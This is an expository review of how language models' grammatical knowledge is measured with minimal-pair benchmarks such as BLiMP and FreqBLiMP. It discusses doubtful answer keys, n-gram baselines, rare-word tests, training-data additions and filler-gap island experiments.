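Llama-3 70B, a large open model from Meta, has the best overall score of these models but scores at chance level on two of the four paradigms. It also scores lower than the much smaller Llama-3 8B on three of them. If it had scored 100% on all four, its overall score would be only 2.7 points higher.

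The paradigm only_npi_scope tests the word "ever", which usually needs a negative or restrictive word such as "not" or "only". "Only those doctors who Karla respects ever conceal many snakes" is acceptable because "only" applies to the whole subject. If "only" moves next to "Karla" ("Those doctors who only Karla respects…"), it applies just to her, so "ever" is no longer acceptable.

In existential_there_quantifiers_2, the acceptable sentence is "Each book is there disturbing Margaret" and the unacceptable one is "There is each book disturbing Margaret". A phrase like "there is" introduces something new, so it sounds wrong before "each" or "every".

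The pair for principle_A_reconstruction is "It's herself who Karen criticized" and the unacceptable "It's herself who criticized Karen". A reflexive normally refers back to something in its own clause, usually the subject. The acceptable sentence meets this requirement if we put "herself" back after the verb, which gives "Karen criticized herself". Linguists call this step reconstruction. Doing the same to the other sentence gives "Herself criticized Karen", which is still unacceptable.

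In sentential_subject_island, "Who have many women's touring Spain embarrassed" asks who was embarrassed by many women's touring Spain. Its partner, "Who have many women's touring embarrassed Spain", is unacceptable because "who" would have to be the object of "touring", which is inside the subject. Linguists call a phrase an island if a question word outside it can't stand for something inside it.

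### The model, the wording or the answer key

As on HANS, a score near 50% may come from a consistent preference rather than guessing, and a score well below 50% clearly isn't guessing. GPT-2 preferred the wrong sentence in 63% of the principle_A_reconstruction pairs, perhaps because "who criticized Karen" has a more common word order than "who Karen criticized". Renduchintala and Bhatia found that a small version of GPT-2 improved on this paradigm early in training and then got worse as it read more text. This could be because the model was learning which word orders are common, but they did not test this.

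People scored 78% on the same paradigm, so most of them recognize the contrast, and Llama's 49.6% is fairly good evidence that the model is weak on it. The weakness need not be permanent, since adding a few examples to the training text helped a small model with this paradigm and most of the other weak ones.

The case against Llama is much weaker for sentential_subject_island, where its 49.9% is little evidence of whether it has learned the rule. Individual people agreed with the answer key only 61% of the time, the same rate as the 5-gram model. The paradigm still passed the human check because it needed only a narrow majority on four of the five pairs. Both sentences in the example above also contain an agreement error, since "many women's touring Spain" should take "has" rather than "have".

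Odd wording is common in BLiMP because a program chose the words. Warstadt and colleagues acknowledged that the program produced sentences like "Sam ran around some glaciers", but argued that this did no harm because both sentences in a pair are equally implausible. In *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*, Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues (2023) question this, asking how one can rule out an interaction between implausible meaning and grammar. They cite evidence that implausibility may affect people's choices even when they compare two sentences directly.

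Doubtful answers also occur elsewhere in the benchmark. In *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, Tang and Qu (2026) re-examined the individual votes on 348 pairs from the original human check. In 19 of them (5.5%), at most half of the raters chose the intended sentence. The raters split evenly on one of these pairs, "James is pleasant to flee from" and "James is apt to flee from", and so did ten language models.

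Tang and Qu point out that disagreement among people doesn't make an item invalid, because it may reflect dialect or differences of degree. But because of such disagreement, a model that always chose the majority's answer would score a few points below 100%. Llama scores about 16 points below, so disputed answers are unlikely to explain most of its errors. In *FreqBLiMP* (2026), a later benchmark in the same style, restricting the generated items to those that human judges supported raised average model accuracy only from 85.4% to 88.2%.

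Asking newer language models to find the bad items is a poor solution. Tang and Qu tried this with Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna. When the models chose between the two sentences, they agreed with the human majority on about 94% to 95% of BLiMP pairs, but caught only 9% to 20% of the pairs whose answer people did not support. A single human judge caught 47%. (With only 19 such pairs, these percentages are imprecise.)

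The models also flagged pairs that people accepted, and other language models often got those pairs wrong, so removing every flagged pair would hide some real failures. Across BLiMP and a Quebec French benchmark, removing the pairs that Gemini flagged raised average accuracy by 5.6 points, while removing the same number at random left it unchanged.

### High scores from simple patterns

Vázquez Martínez and colleagues also argue that some high scores on BLiMP mean little. In four of its six subject-verb agreement paradigms, the verb comes right after its subject noun, as in "These casseroles disgust Kayla", so a model can solve them by knowing which words tend to appear next to each other. The other two paradigms put a distracting noun in between, as in "A sketch of lights doesn't appear". A model that matches the verb to the nearest noun will get these wrong, but it can solve all six paradigms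 by matching the verb to the leftmost noun.

A sentence like "The girls' brother sings" would distinguish this shortcut from the grammatical rule, because its leftmost noun is plural but its verb must be singular. None of the six paradigms contains such sentences, so even a perfect score on all six could not show whether a model had learned the shortcut or the rule.

To test how well a model can do using word sequences alone, Vázquez Martínez and colleagues compared BabyBERTa, a small Transformer trained on about five million words of speech to children, with 5-gram models trained on the same text. One 5-gram model counted sequences of words, and another counted sequences of grammatical categories, such as noun and verb. BabyBERTa's developers had also created Zorro, a BLiMP-style benchmark with 23 paradigms and a vocabulary that young children would know.

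| | BabyBERTa | 5-gram, words | 5-gram, categories | Paradigms on which either 5-gram model beat BabyBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | 60.7% | 50.7% | 37.9% | 23 of 67 |
| Zorro | 78.9% | 63.4% | 57.6% | 11 of 23 |

(The paper's text gives 21 rather than 23 for BLiMP and attributes BabyBERTa's 78.9% to the 5-gram model, but the detailed scores fit the figures above better.)

On one of these paradigms, the word model scored 100% and BabyBERTa scored 43.6%. The paradigm has pairs like "Tara thinks that she sounded like Wayne" and "Tara thinks that herself sounded like Wayne". The unacceptable sentence contains an unlikely sequence of words, "that herself sounded", so a model can reject it without any knowledge of clauses. But BabyBERTa did poorly on BLiMP, and in at least four of the 23 paradigms where the 5-gram score was higher, that score was still below 50%.

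The researchers then wrote a simple rule for each paradigm by hand. In one Zorro paradigm about islands, for example, choosing the sentence whose third-last word is "the" always gives the right answer. These rules averaged 94.0% on Zorro and 84.35% on BLiMP, slightly more than Llama-3 70B.

This comparison shows how repetitive the templates are, but it's unfair to language models. The researchers could look at the sentences and the answers before writing a separate rule for each paradigm. Training a language model only to predict ordinary text doesn't reward it for learning that the third-last word should be "the".

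### Sentences from the linguistics literature

Vázquez Martínez and colleagues recommend the LI-Adger dataset as an alternative to templates. It contains 519 sentence types, 300 from the journal *Linguistic Inquiry* and 219 from a textbook by David Adger, with eight handwritten, plausible sentences of each type. One pair is "John tried to win" and "John tried himself to win". The dataset covers more kinds of structure than BLiMP. It also includes human acceptability ratings for each sentence, so researchers can compare degrees of acceptability as well as right and wrong answers.

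The researchers arranged the sentences into 2,391 minimal pairs and tested several neural models, including BabyBERTa. All of them were further from human accuracy than on BLiMP. The researchers also tested a trigram model, which predicts each word from only the two before it. With scores adjusted for sentence length and word frequency, the trigram model did about as well as the BabyBERTa models and came close to a RoBERTa model (a Transformer related to BERT) trained on 10 million words. A model can therefore also score well on handwritten sentences by using only short word sequences.

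Vázquez Martínez and colleagues also measured how much the scores varied among the eight sentences of each type, which share a structure but contain different words. Human ratings varied by 0.288 standard deviations on average, and the neural models' scores varied by 0.451 to 0.554. They take this as a sign that the models don't judge sentences as people do.

That conclusion is stronger than the comparison supports. A sentence is less probable when its message is unlikely, so even a model with perfect grammar would give different probabilities to eight sentences about different things. Comparing sentences within minimal pairs is fairer, and Hu and colleagues found that differences in probability within pairs correlated with differences in human ratings.

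The LI-Adger sentences have doubtful labels too. "Sarah accurately counted the change" is supposed to be worse than "Sarah counted the change accurately", but people gave them almost the same rating (1.21 and 1.23 on a standardised scale). Scoring that pair as right or wrong would penalise a model for missing a distinction that people hardly make.

### What a baseline can show

Neural models do much better than word-sequence models on many BLiMP paradigms, and these are the informative ones. Given pairs such as "Should Monica ever grin?" and "Monica should ever grin", the 5-gram model of 2019 chose the question only 1% of the time, whereas GPT-2 chose it 67% of the time. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues accept that neural models may have captured some structural property where they clearly beat a 5-gram model. Millière, who reviewed a wider range of experiments, concludes that modern neural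 networks are sensitive to sentence structure beyond surface heuristics.

Beating a baseline rules out only the shortcut that the baseline uses. GPT-2 scored 100% on a paradigm with sentences like "A lot of actresses that thought about Alice healed themselves", where the incorrect version has "herself" instead of "themselves". The 5-gram model scored 58%, so short word sequences can't explain GPT-2's result. Matching the pronoun to the nearest noun, "Alice", can't explain it either, because that would favour "herself". But matching it to the leftmost noun would give the right answer.

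Conversely, a model may not be using a shortcut that would pass a test. If GPT-2 made verbs agree with the leftmost noun, a distracting noun later in the sentence would make no difference, but Warstadt and colleagues found that its accuracy fell by 22 points when there was one. BabyBERTa scored only 29.0% and 35.6% on the two paradigms with distracting nouns, so it wasn't using the leftmost noun either. Its errors look more like the result of agreeing with the nearest noun. For both models, the pattern of scores across paradigms is better evidence of how the model chooses a verb than the existence of a rule that could have solved them all.

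*Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* describes an experiment in which researchers strengthened several attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in a text, in Pythia 1B, a small open model. Subject-verb agreement on BLiMP improved only in the paradigms with distracting nouns. This fits the view that those paradigms require something that the adjacent-word paradigms do not.

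*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports that language models use overlapping units for different kinds of agreement. This overlap is easier to explain if the models learned something general about agreement than if they relied on a separate word pattern for each paradigm. But a shared shortcut could also explain it, because a model that always relied on the nearest noun could use the same units for every kind of agreement.

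## The same grammar with rare words or a few added training examples

A grammatical rule applies to every word of the right kind, so a model that has learned the rule should be able to apply it to words that were rare in its training text. Researchers began testing this on agreement in 2018 and extended the tests to all of BLiMP in 2026. Other experiments keep the test the same and change the training text, to find out whether a model fails on a contrast because the text contained too few examples of it.

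### Nonsense sentences and unlikely verbs

Noam Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical but meaningless. Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) built a test on this idea in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*. They replaced each noun, verb and adjective in sentences from four languages with a random word of the same grammatical type and number. "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". Knowing which things usually do which actions doesn't help a model choose between "find" and "finds" here.

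Their LSTM's accuracy fell from 92.1% on the original sentences to 85.5% on the nonsense ones in Italian, and from 81.0% to 74.1% in English, where a 5-gram model got only 43.4% of the nonsense sentences right. The English average combines two constructions. Accuracy fell from 89.6% to 68.7% when a clause separated the subject from its verb, but rose from 67.5% to 82.5% when two verbs shared a subject, apparently because some of the original sentences were ambiguous ("if you have any questions or need/needs"). There were only 41 original English sentences, so the English figures are imprecise.

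Testing only a small set of hand-picked verbs can also inflate a model's score. Newman, Ang and colleagues (2021), in *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, kept the test sentences but tried over a thousand verbs in each. On BLiMP's agreement templates, the accuracy of the largest GPT-2 fell from 91% with the original verbs to 75%. Models did worst on verbs to which they assigned low probability in the sentence. Newman and colleagues also calculated that GPT-2 would produce the right form 82% of the time if the verb were sampled from its own predictions. The 75% better measures how widely the model applies the rule, while the 82% is closer to how grammatical its own writing would be. Some of GPT-2's apparent errors may be grammatical, though, since "The officer experience" could continue "is overwhelming".

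Lasri, Lenci and Poibeau (2022), in *Does BERT really agree?*, generated 10,000 nonsense sentences for each of nine templates. BERT lost little accuracy on most templates without an attractor, but fell close to chance on those with one, such as "The gift in the origins reflects". Goldberg's score of 81% with one attractor came from far fewer nonsense sentences and combined all sentence types. Lasri and colleagues then replaced one word at a time in real Wikipedia sentences. When an attractor was present, replacing the words nearest the verb had the largest effect, even when those words belonged to a different clause and had no bearing on agreement. BERT therefore seems to have relied partly on familiar word sequences around the verb.

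### BLiMP in three frequency bands

Nonsense sentences break up familiar combinations, but the words themselves may be common. White and Arase built *FreqBLiMP* to vary how common they are. They measured frequency on the Zipf scale, which is logarithmic:

Zipf value = log₁₀(occurrences per billion words)

A word with a Zipf value of 3 occurs about once in a million words, and each additional point means the word is ten times as frequent. White and Arase regenerated all 67 BLiMP paradigms in three frequency bands. Each band has 1,000 pairs per paradigm, or 67,000 in total. They controlled the frequency of nouns, verbs and adjectives, but not of names or grammatical words like "the". The examples below come from passive_1, which tests whether a verb can be made passive.

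| Band | Zipf values | Approximate frequency | Acceptable / unacceptable verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 3.5–5.5 | 3 to 300 per million words | Andrea isn't *avoided* / *responded* by Irene |
| Rare | 2.4–3.2 | 0.25 to 1.6 per million words | All fitters are *lauded* / *toiled* by most laymen |
| Very rare | 1.2–2.2 | one in 6 to 60 million words | These enterprisers were *lugged* / *lolled* by the gasman |

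White and Arase tested seven models trained only on next-word prediction: two sizes each of Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 4, and Mistral 7B. Their main score was the usual one for BLiMP, which compares the probabilities of the two sentences in a pair. They also tried two other methods. In one, they put a statement before each sentence saying that it is acceptable. In the other, they asked the model whether each sentence is acceptable and compared the probabilities of "Yes".

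Rare words made both sentences in a pair much less probable, and overall accuracy fell by only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points from the common to the very rare band. It fell least for Qwen2.5 7B (78.1% to 77.5%) and most for Gemma 4 31B (78.6% to 76.0%), so a larger model wasn't necessarily more robust.

There is good evidence that BLiMP scores don't depend mainly on familiar phrases. White and Arase looked up pairs of related words, such as a verb and its object, in a large collection of American English. In the original BLiMP, 9.3% of the pairs never occurred in that collection, compared with 86.3% in the version with very rare words. Average accuracy was only 3.7 points lower on the rare-word version, and part of that drop came from regenerating the sentences rather than from the rarer words.

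### Facts about single words

The small overall change is again an average of very different results. The table gives accuracy averaged over the seven models, using sentence probability.

| Contrast | Common | Rare | Very rare | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| passive_1 | 80.4% | 74.9% | 65.8% | −14.7 |
| principle_A_domain_3 | 66.4% | 54.5% | 55.6% | −10.7 |
| Gender of reflexive pronouns | 97.4% | 90.8% | 90.1% | −7.3 |
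| Number of reflexive pronouns | 97.8% | 96.0% | 95.2% | −2.6 |
| Determiner-noun agreement (8 paradigms) | 92.5% | 93.4% | 93.2% | +0.7 |
| Subject-verb agreement (6 paradigms) | 83.4% | 87.2% | 85.8% | +2.5 |

(White and Arase calculated the changes before rounding.)

The contrasts that suffered most depend on facts that a reader can't see in the sentence. Normally, only verbs that take an object can be made passive, and the spelling of "lug" and "loll" doesn't show which one does. A model must have encountered the verb often enough to learn this. In principle_A_domain_3, one acceptable sentence is "Every songster imagines a bhikkhuni edifies herself". Its partner swaps the two noun phrases, so that "herself" would have to refer to the songster. Choosing correctly requires both the usual rule for reflexives and the knowledge that a bhikkhuni is a Buddhist nun.

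Agreement is easier with unknown words because the sentence usually shows whether they are singular or plural. For example, "most" shows that "zombis" is plural, even if the reader doesn't know the word. Rare words can even help by replacing familiar phrases that mislead. In "This lieutenant who had shoved most sergeants has incorporated some takeovers", the familiar sequence "sergeants have" favours the wrong verb, "have". "Zombis have" is much less familiar, so it misleads less. Attractors inside relative clauses, such as "sergeants" here, lower the typical model's accuracy by 24.3 points with common words and 17.1 points with very rare ones, which is still a large drop.

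Gender and number agreement in reflexive pronouns both require the model to match a pronoun to the right noun. If rare words had damaged that ability, the two scores should have fallen by similar amounts. The gender score fell nearly three times as far, which suggests that the model lacked knowledge of the nouns.

The largest fall, 24.4 points in a paradigm called tough_vs_raising_1, mixes the effect of rare words with an imbalance between the acceptable and unacceptable sentences. The acceptable sentences are like "All girls are tedious to treasure", and the unacceptable ones use words like "supposed" instead of "tedious". English has few words that behave like "supposed", so White and Arase had to reuse common ones. In the rare band, all the critical words in the acceptable sentences were in the intended frequency range, but only 10.7% of those in the unacceptable sentences were. Accuracy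 fell from 46.8% to 27.3%. A companion paradigm had the opposite imbalance, and its accuracy rose from 77.5% to 90.4%. Both changes would be expected if the models simply scored the sentence with the more common word higher.

A score that barely changes when the words are rarer can also mislead. On a paradigm about verbs that can drop their object, six of the models averaged 66.6% with common words and 65.0% with very rare ones when scored by sentence probability. When the same models answered yes or no, their accuracy fell from 87.0% to 72.6%. The sentence-probability score may have changed so little because it reflected little of the models' knowledge even with common words.

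### Whether not knowing a word is a failure of grammar

Someone who understands passives but has never met "loll" may still reject "These enterprisers were lugged by the gasman" or accept the version with "lolled". Suppose a model always chose correctly when it had learned both verbs and guessed otherwise. Its accuracy would be 80.4% if it had learned both verbs in 61% of pairs, and 65.8% if it had learned both in 32%. The fall in passive_1 could therefore occur even if the model's rule about passives were intact.

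On the other hand, whether a verb takes an object is a grammatical fact, even though it concerns only one word, and a model that doesn't know it will make grammatical errors with that verb. So it seems fair to count the fall as a gap in the model's knowledge of English, but not as evidence that it lacks the general rule. A fairer test of the rule would first show the model that the verb takes an object, for example with "The gasman lugged some crates", and then present the passive.

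An earlier experiment on agreement separated the two kinds of failure. In *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers*, Wei, Garrette and colleagues (2021) removed from BERT's training data every sentence that contained any of 60 chosen verbs. They then put some sentences back and trained models from scratch, so that each model saw each verb form a fixed number of times, from 1 to 10,000. The models made fewer agreement errors with the forms they had seen more often.

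To find out why, Wei and colleagues trained small classifiers to predict from BERT's internal representations whether a sentence needed a singular or plural verb, and whether a given verb form was singular or plural. Accuracy on the first task didn't depend on how rare the verb was, but accuracy on the second was poor for rare verbs. The combined errors on the two tasks were close to BERT's agreement errors. BERT behaved as if it had learned the agreement rule but not which form of a rare verb was singular and which was plural. Learning that took roughly 10 to 100 examples of the verb.

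That explanation doesn't cover every error. When one form of a verb was much more common than the other, BERT tended to choose it even when it was wrong and the classifier showed that the model had the information to tell the two forms apart. White and Arase drew both verbs in a passive_1 pair from the same frequency band, so such an imbalance is less likely to explain the fall there.

### Doubtful pairs with rare words

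Three native speakers judged 720 pairs from 12 paradigms for *FreqBLiMP*. In the eight paradigms where models' accuracy had dropped, the judges couldn't decide on 15.6% of pairs with common words and 32.5% with very rare ones. When they did decide, their accuracy fell from 97.7% to 87.7%. In three paradigms where models had held steady, the judges' accuracy stayed near 98%. They had trouble with "Every opa isn't slicing himself" and the same sentence with "itself", because they didn't know that an opa is a grandfather.

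People and models therefore had trouble with the same kinds of contrast, which supports the view that missing vocabulary is a large part of the problem, though it doesn't explain all of the models' decline. On the eight paradigms, accuracy on the yes-or-no question fell by 6.7 points from common to very rare words. Keeping only the pairs whose answer at least two of the three judges supported reduced the drop to 4.2 points. That figure is only a rough guide, because each frequency band had different sentences and the filter removed more of them in some bands than in others.

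*Lexical Popularity* (Ruzzetti, Zanzotto and Caselli, 2026) found a much larger effect on agreement. They replaced nouns and verbs in four BLiMP phenomena with synonyms, most of them rarer, and tested four models from the OLMo and Pythia families. Accuracy fell from 87–90% to about 75% on subject-verb agreement, and from about 95% to 83% on determiner-noun agreement.

These models are older than most of those White and Arase tested, which may explain some of the difference. But Ruzzetti and colleagues checked mainly that each new sentence kept its meaning, and words with the same meaning can follow different grammatical rules. For example, "furniture" and "chairs" can describe the same objects, but only "chairs" works after "these". White and Arase labelled each new word with properties such as whether it can be counted, and chose words that fitted the template. Their result is therefore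 better evidence about the effect of rare words, although the synonym test suggests that agreement scores may not stay steady under every way of changing the words.

### Adding examples to the training text

If models fail on some contrasts because they have seen too few examples, adding examples should help. Renduchintala and Bhatia tested this on the nine BLiMP paradigms where a small GPT-2 (124 million parameters) scored below 50%. The model had trained for 20 passes over 100 million tokens of web text.

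For each paradigm, they trained a new model from scratch, replacing 1% of the web text with text written by a larger language model. They gave the larger model the paradigm's sentence template, a genre and a few words to include, and asked for a natural passage containing a sentence that fit the template. The million added tokens contained about 3,000 sentences of the intended kind. They also trained models with a tenth and a hundredth of that amount. As a control, they trained one model with 1% of the web text replaced by machine-written text that didn't target any paradigm.

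The table shows accuracy for each amount of added text, starting with the paradigm that gained most from the full 1%. The third column gives the lowest and highest scores on that paradigm in the ten runs that did not target it, including the unmodified model and the control.

| Paradigm | Unmodified | Ten other runs | 0.01% added | 0.1% added | 1% added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| only_npi_scope | 20.9 | 17.0–45.4 | 41.9 | 31.0 | 69.4 |
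| principle_A_reconstruction | 37.2 | 28.1–50.8 | 72.3 | 71.3 | 78.9 |
| existential_there_quantifiers_2 | 23.4 | 6.5–23.4 | 13.2 | 25.2 | 51.8 |
| left_branch_island_echo_question | 45.3 | 36.2–55.9 | 49.3 | 52.5 | 63.2 |
| wh_vs_that_with_gap_long_distance | 23.8 | 23.3–33.3 | 26.4 | 28.6 | 41.2 |
| coordinate_structure_constraint_complex_left_branch | 46.5 | 40.7–56.2 | 52.7 | 59.3 | 62.4 |
| matrix_question_npi_licensor_present | 30.8 | 19.2–38.3 | 38.1 | 35.1 | 44.2 |
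| sentential_subject_island | 40.4 | 31.3–49.5 | 40.5 | 43.9 | 52.2 |
| principle_A_c_command | 49.0 | 44.9–51.9 | 46.1 | 49.6 | 46.0 |

With 1% of added text, eight of the nine paradigms improved, and all eight scored higher than in any of the other runs. Overall BLiMP accuracy was also slightly higher in every targeted run, so the gains did not reduce accuracy on the rest of the benchmark. The most striking result is principle_A_reconstruction ("It's herself who Karen criticized"), where about 30 examples, each seen 20 times, raised accuracy from 37.2% to 72.3%. Using a hundred times as many examples raised it only another 6.6 points.

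The improvements were uneven. Only four paradigms ended clearly above chance. Two finished at about 52%, which is indistinguishable from guessing on 1,000 pairs, and two were still below 50%. More text did not always help. On only_npi_scope, accuracy was 41.9% with the smallest amount of text, 31.0% with ten times as much, and 69.4% with the full amount.

Random variation between runs could explain that dip. Accuracy on only_npi_scope reached 45.4% in a run aimed at a different paradigm, so neither of the smaller amounts clearly had an effect. Each amount was tested in only one run, and repeating the runs with different random starting points would show how much of the unevenness is noise.

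### Too little data, or a learned sentence pattern

Renduchintala and Bhatia conclude that the main obstacle was scarce data, not the design of the network. The results support their conclusion about the design for the paradigms that improved clearly, because GPT-2 learned to tell those sentences apart. But the added sentences followed the template of the acceptable test sentences, so the model may have learned that sentence pattern rather than the principle behind it.

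For principle_A_reconstruction, the template was "It's", a reflexive, a word like "who", a subject and a verb phrase. From enough sentences like that, a model could learn to predict a noun phrase rather than a verb after "It's herself who". This alone would make "It's herself who Karen criticized" more probable than "It's herself who criticized Karen", even if the model had not learned whom "herself" refers to. The small model scored 78.9%, far above Llama-3 70B's 49.6%, but Llama had no such training.

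The one paradigm that did not improve, principle_A_c_command, fits this explanation. In seven of the others, the two sentences in a pair arrange nearly the same words in different orders, so learning the right order is enough. In principle_A_c_command, only the pronoun changes, as in "A lot of actresses that thought about Alice healed themselves" and the same sentence with "herself". The correct pronoun depends on which noun is the subject, not on the template, and the added examples did not teach the model to find the subject.

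Renduchintala and Bhatia suggest instead that this paradigm is hard because the pronoun is far from its noun and another noun is closer, and that models may need more examples to learn it. Both explanations could be true. The larger GPT-2 of 2019 got this paradigm right every time, so the network's basic design is not the obstacle.

Results on related paradigms also help to compare the explanations. A model that had learned from only_npi_scope that "ever" must be in the scope of a suitable word should also do better on the matching paradigm with "not" instead of "only". Accuracy on that paradigm fell from 62.6% to 49.4%. It also fell in every other run, so the added examples may not have caused the drop, but there is no sign that examples with "only" helped the model with "not". With added examples for principle_A_reconstruction, accuracy on principle_A_domain_3 rose from 63.4% to 68.7%,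 barely above the 67.2% reached in an unrelated run.

The gain on only_npi_scope might even be limited to the word "ever". *BLiMPPI* (2026), a newer benchmark for words like "ever" and "any", points out that all 7,000 BLiMP pairs that test such words use "ever". Testing the retrained model on "any" would be a simple check.

Small models often fail to generalise from one kind of sentence to another. In *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?*, Oba, Oseki and colleagues (2024) added sentences with invented words to a small model's training text, up to 100 times each. Some were identical to the acceptable test sentence, some had the same structure but different words, and others differed in both. For example, the three kinds of sentence might show that an invented noun is feminine by following it with "has devoted herself", "is painting herself" and "judges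 her work" respectively.

The models learned from identical sentences. For some phenomena they learned nothing from sentences that differed only in their words, and they rarely learned from sentences with a different structure. This makes the pattern explanation more plausible for a model as small as Renduchintala and Bhatia's, but it isn't direct evidence, because Oba and colleagues taught the models the properties of new words, not a new rule.

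### A test that would separate the explanations

The simplest further test would use pairs in which both sentences fit the trained pattern. For example, "It's himself who Karen's brother criticized" is acceptable, and "It's herself who Karen's brother criticized" is not. A model that had learned whom the pronoun refers to would score the first higher, but word order alone would give a model no basis for doing so.

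The training text could also include many ordinary sentences with reflexives ("Karen criticized herself") and many of the form "It's Bill who Karen criticized", but none that combine the two. If accuracy on "It's herself who Karen criticized" then rose well beyond the variation between runs, the model must have combined what it learned from each kind. A further control would add 30 examples of the unacceptable order. If those changed the model's preference just as quickly, the original gain would be weak evidence that the model had learned the grammar.

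*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) offers a way to choose such training sentences using influence functions, which estimate how much each sentence contributed to a model's behaviour. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, the researchers set aside the direct examples and collected the 60,000 most influential sentences that remained. Pairs of grammatically similar phenomena shared twice as many of these sentences as unrelated pairs. This suggests that models learn about one construction from others, and adding or removing the sentences would test it directly.

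Even success on new patterns might not prove that a model stores a general rule. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, note that a system that only stores examples can make the same predictions as one that has formed abstractions, so they examined internal representations instead. In six pretrained models, the representation of a word like "walk" used as a verb contained one part common to verbs, one common to all uses of "walk", and one specific to "walk" as a verb.

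## Questions and their gaps: testing for a general syntactic rule

A model that has learned a single sentence pattern can pass many tests of grammar. Questions with "what" and "who" allow a stricter test, because most linguistic theories use one rule to explain these questions, relative clauses and several other constructions that look different. A model that has learned this rule should apply it to all of them. In tests based on word probabilities, models have done well on some of these constructions and poorly on others. Researchers have therefore also altered models' internal states to find out whether the constructions share a mechanism.

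### Fillers, gaps and islands

In "What did you see?", the word "what" is the object of "see", although English objects normally follow the verb. Linguists call "what" the filler, the empty place after "see" the gap, and the link between them a filler-gap dependency. They mark the gap with a line, as in "What did you see __?" A filler and a gap must occur together. "I know what Mary bought __ today" is acceptable, but "I know that Mary bought __ today" is unacceptable because it has a gap without a filler, and "I know what Mary bought cheese today" is unacceptable because it has a filler without a gap.

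| Construction | Example |
|---|---|
| Embedded question | I know what Mary bought __ |
| Relative clause | The snacks that Mary bought __ were stale |
| Cleft | It is these snacks that Mary bought __ |
| Topicalization | These snacks, Mary bought __ |
| Tough-movement | These snacks are tough to buy __ |

The filler can be far from the gap, as in "What did you say that Ann thinks Mary bought __?" But a filler outside an island can't belong to a gap inside it. Relative clauses are islands, so "What did Mary buy the bag that carried __?" is unacceptable, even though "Mary bought the bag that carried the cheese" is fine. Clauses that begin with "whether" or "after" are usually islands too. The restriction holds for every construction in the table, so "These snacks, Mary bought the bag that carried __" is just as bad.

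Experiments suggest that children respect some islands from about age three, though nobody teaches them to. Islands are therefore a standard example in the poverty of the stimulus argument, which holds that some grammatical knowledge must be innate because children know more grammar than they could learn from the language they hear. Language models have no built-in grammatical rules, so researchers use them to test how much a learner can pick up from text alone.

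### Four versions of a sentence

BLiMP's island paradigms compare two sentences at a time. The usual filler-gap test compares four, with or without a filler and with or without a gap. Researchers measure the surprisal, S, of the word after the verb (in bold below), because this word shows whether there is a gap. With a base-2 logarithm, surprisal is measured in bits, and each additional bit halves the word's probability, so 7 bits means a probability of 1 in 128. The numbers in the table below are invented.

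| Condition | Ordinary clause | Bits | Inside an island | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filler, gap | I know that Mary bought **today** | 12 | I know that Mary bought the bag that carried **today** | 12 |
| Filler, gap | I know what Mary bought **today** | 7 | I know what Mary bought the bag that carried **today** | 11 |
| No filler, no gap | I know that Mary bought **cheese** | 6 | I know that Mary bought the bag that carried **cheese** | 6 |
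| Filler, no gap | I know what Mary bought **cheese** | 8 | I know what Mary bought the bag that carried **cheese** | 6.5 |

A filler should make a gap less surprising and an object more surprising. The interaction combines the two effects:

interaction = [S(no filler, gap) − S(filler, gap)] − [S(no filler, no gap) − S(filler, no gap)]

This gives (12 − 7) − (6 − 8) = 7 bits in the ordinary clause and (12 − 11) − (6 − 6.5) = 1.5 bits inside the island. Each bracket compares the same word in two contexts, so it doesn't matter whether "cheese" is generally more common than "today" after a verb.

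A model that has learned about islands should, by a strict standard, show no interaction inside them, because the filler can't belong to a gap there. A looser standard requires only that the interaction be smaller than in an ordinary clause. The invented model meets only the looser standard.

Even a perfect speaker wouldn't rule out "cheese" after "I know what Mary bought", since the sentence could continue "cheese for". The filler "what" should make an object less likely, but it isn't obvious by how much.

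### Early successes and a harder test

Ethan Wilcox and colleagues used this design in 2018 to test LSTM language models on embedded questions. In *Generalizations across filler-gap dependencies in neural language models*, Howitt, Nair and colleagues (2024) count the results as evidence that such models capture English island constraints. In *Filling in the Mechanisms*, Desai and Nair (2026) add that later work extended the positive results to Transformers and various other islands.

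However, a model could do well on islands with a shortcut, such as never predicting a gap inside a relative clause or a clause with "after". A model using this shortcut would fail on exceptions to the island rule. In "Which report did you file __ without reading __?", the second gap is inside an island, but it is acceptable because there is another gap outside the island. Linguists call the second gap a parasitic gap. Filling the first gap with an object, as in "Which report did you file the letter without reading __?", makes the sentence unacceptable.

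Across-the-board movement is a similar exception. A filler normally can't belong to a gap in only one of two clauses joined by "and", but it can belong to gaps in both. "I know what Mary cooked __ and John ate __" is acceptable, but "I know what Mary cooked __ and John ate soup" is not.

Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) tested both patterns in *Large Language Models and the Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus*. They checked whether a model gave the acceptable sentence in a pair the higher probability. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) reviewed this research in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*. They report that an LSTM and a Transformer trained on about 10 million words of conversation with children scored barely above chance on both patterns.

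When Lan and his co-authors added artificial examples of the two patterns to the training text, one of the models improved considerably. They tentatively take this as support for the poverty of the stimulus argument. Since the model could learn the patterns from enough examples, its earlier failure suggests that the language children hear contains too few, and that children who master the patterns must rely on something else.

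This inference assumes that another learner without innate grammar couldn't get more out of the same text. The model may also have learned the added patterns without learning the rule behind them, as may have happened with the sentences that Renduchintala and Bhatia added for BLiMP.

### When the interaction hides a wrong preference

Pairwise comparison is a stricter criterion than the interaction. Suppose that in the ordinary clause, a model's surprisal for "today" is 12 bits without a filler and 9 with one, and its surprisal for "cheese" is 4 bits without a filler and 8 with one. The interaction is still (12 − 9) − (4 − 8) = 7 bits. But after "I know what Mary bought", the model assigns the ungrammatical "cheese" (8 bits) twice the probability of the grammatical "today" (9 bits).

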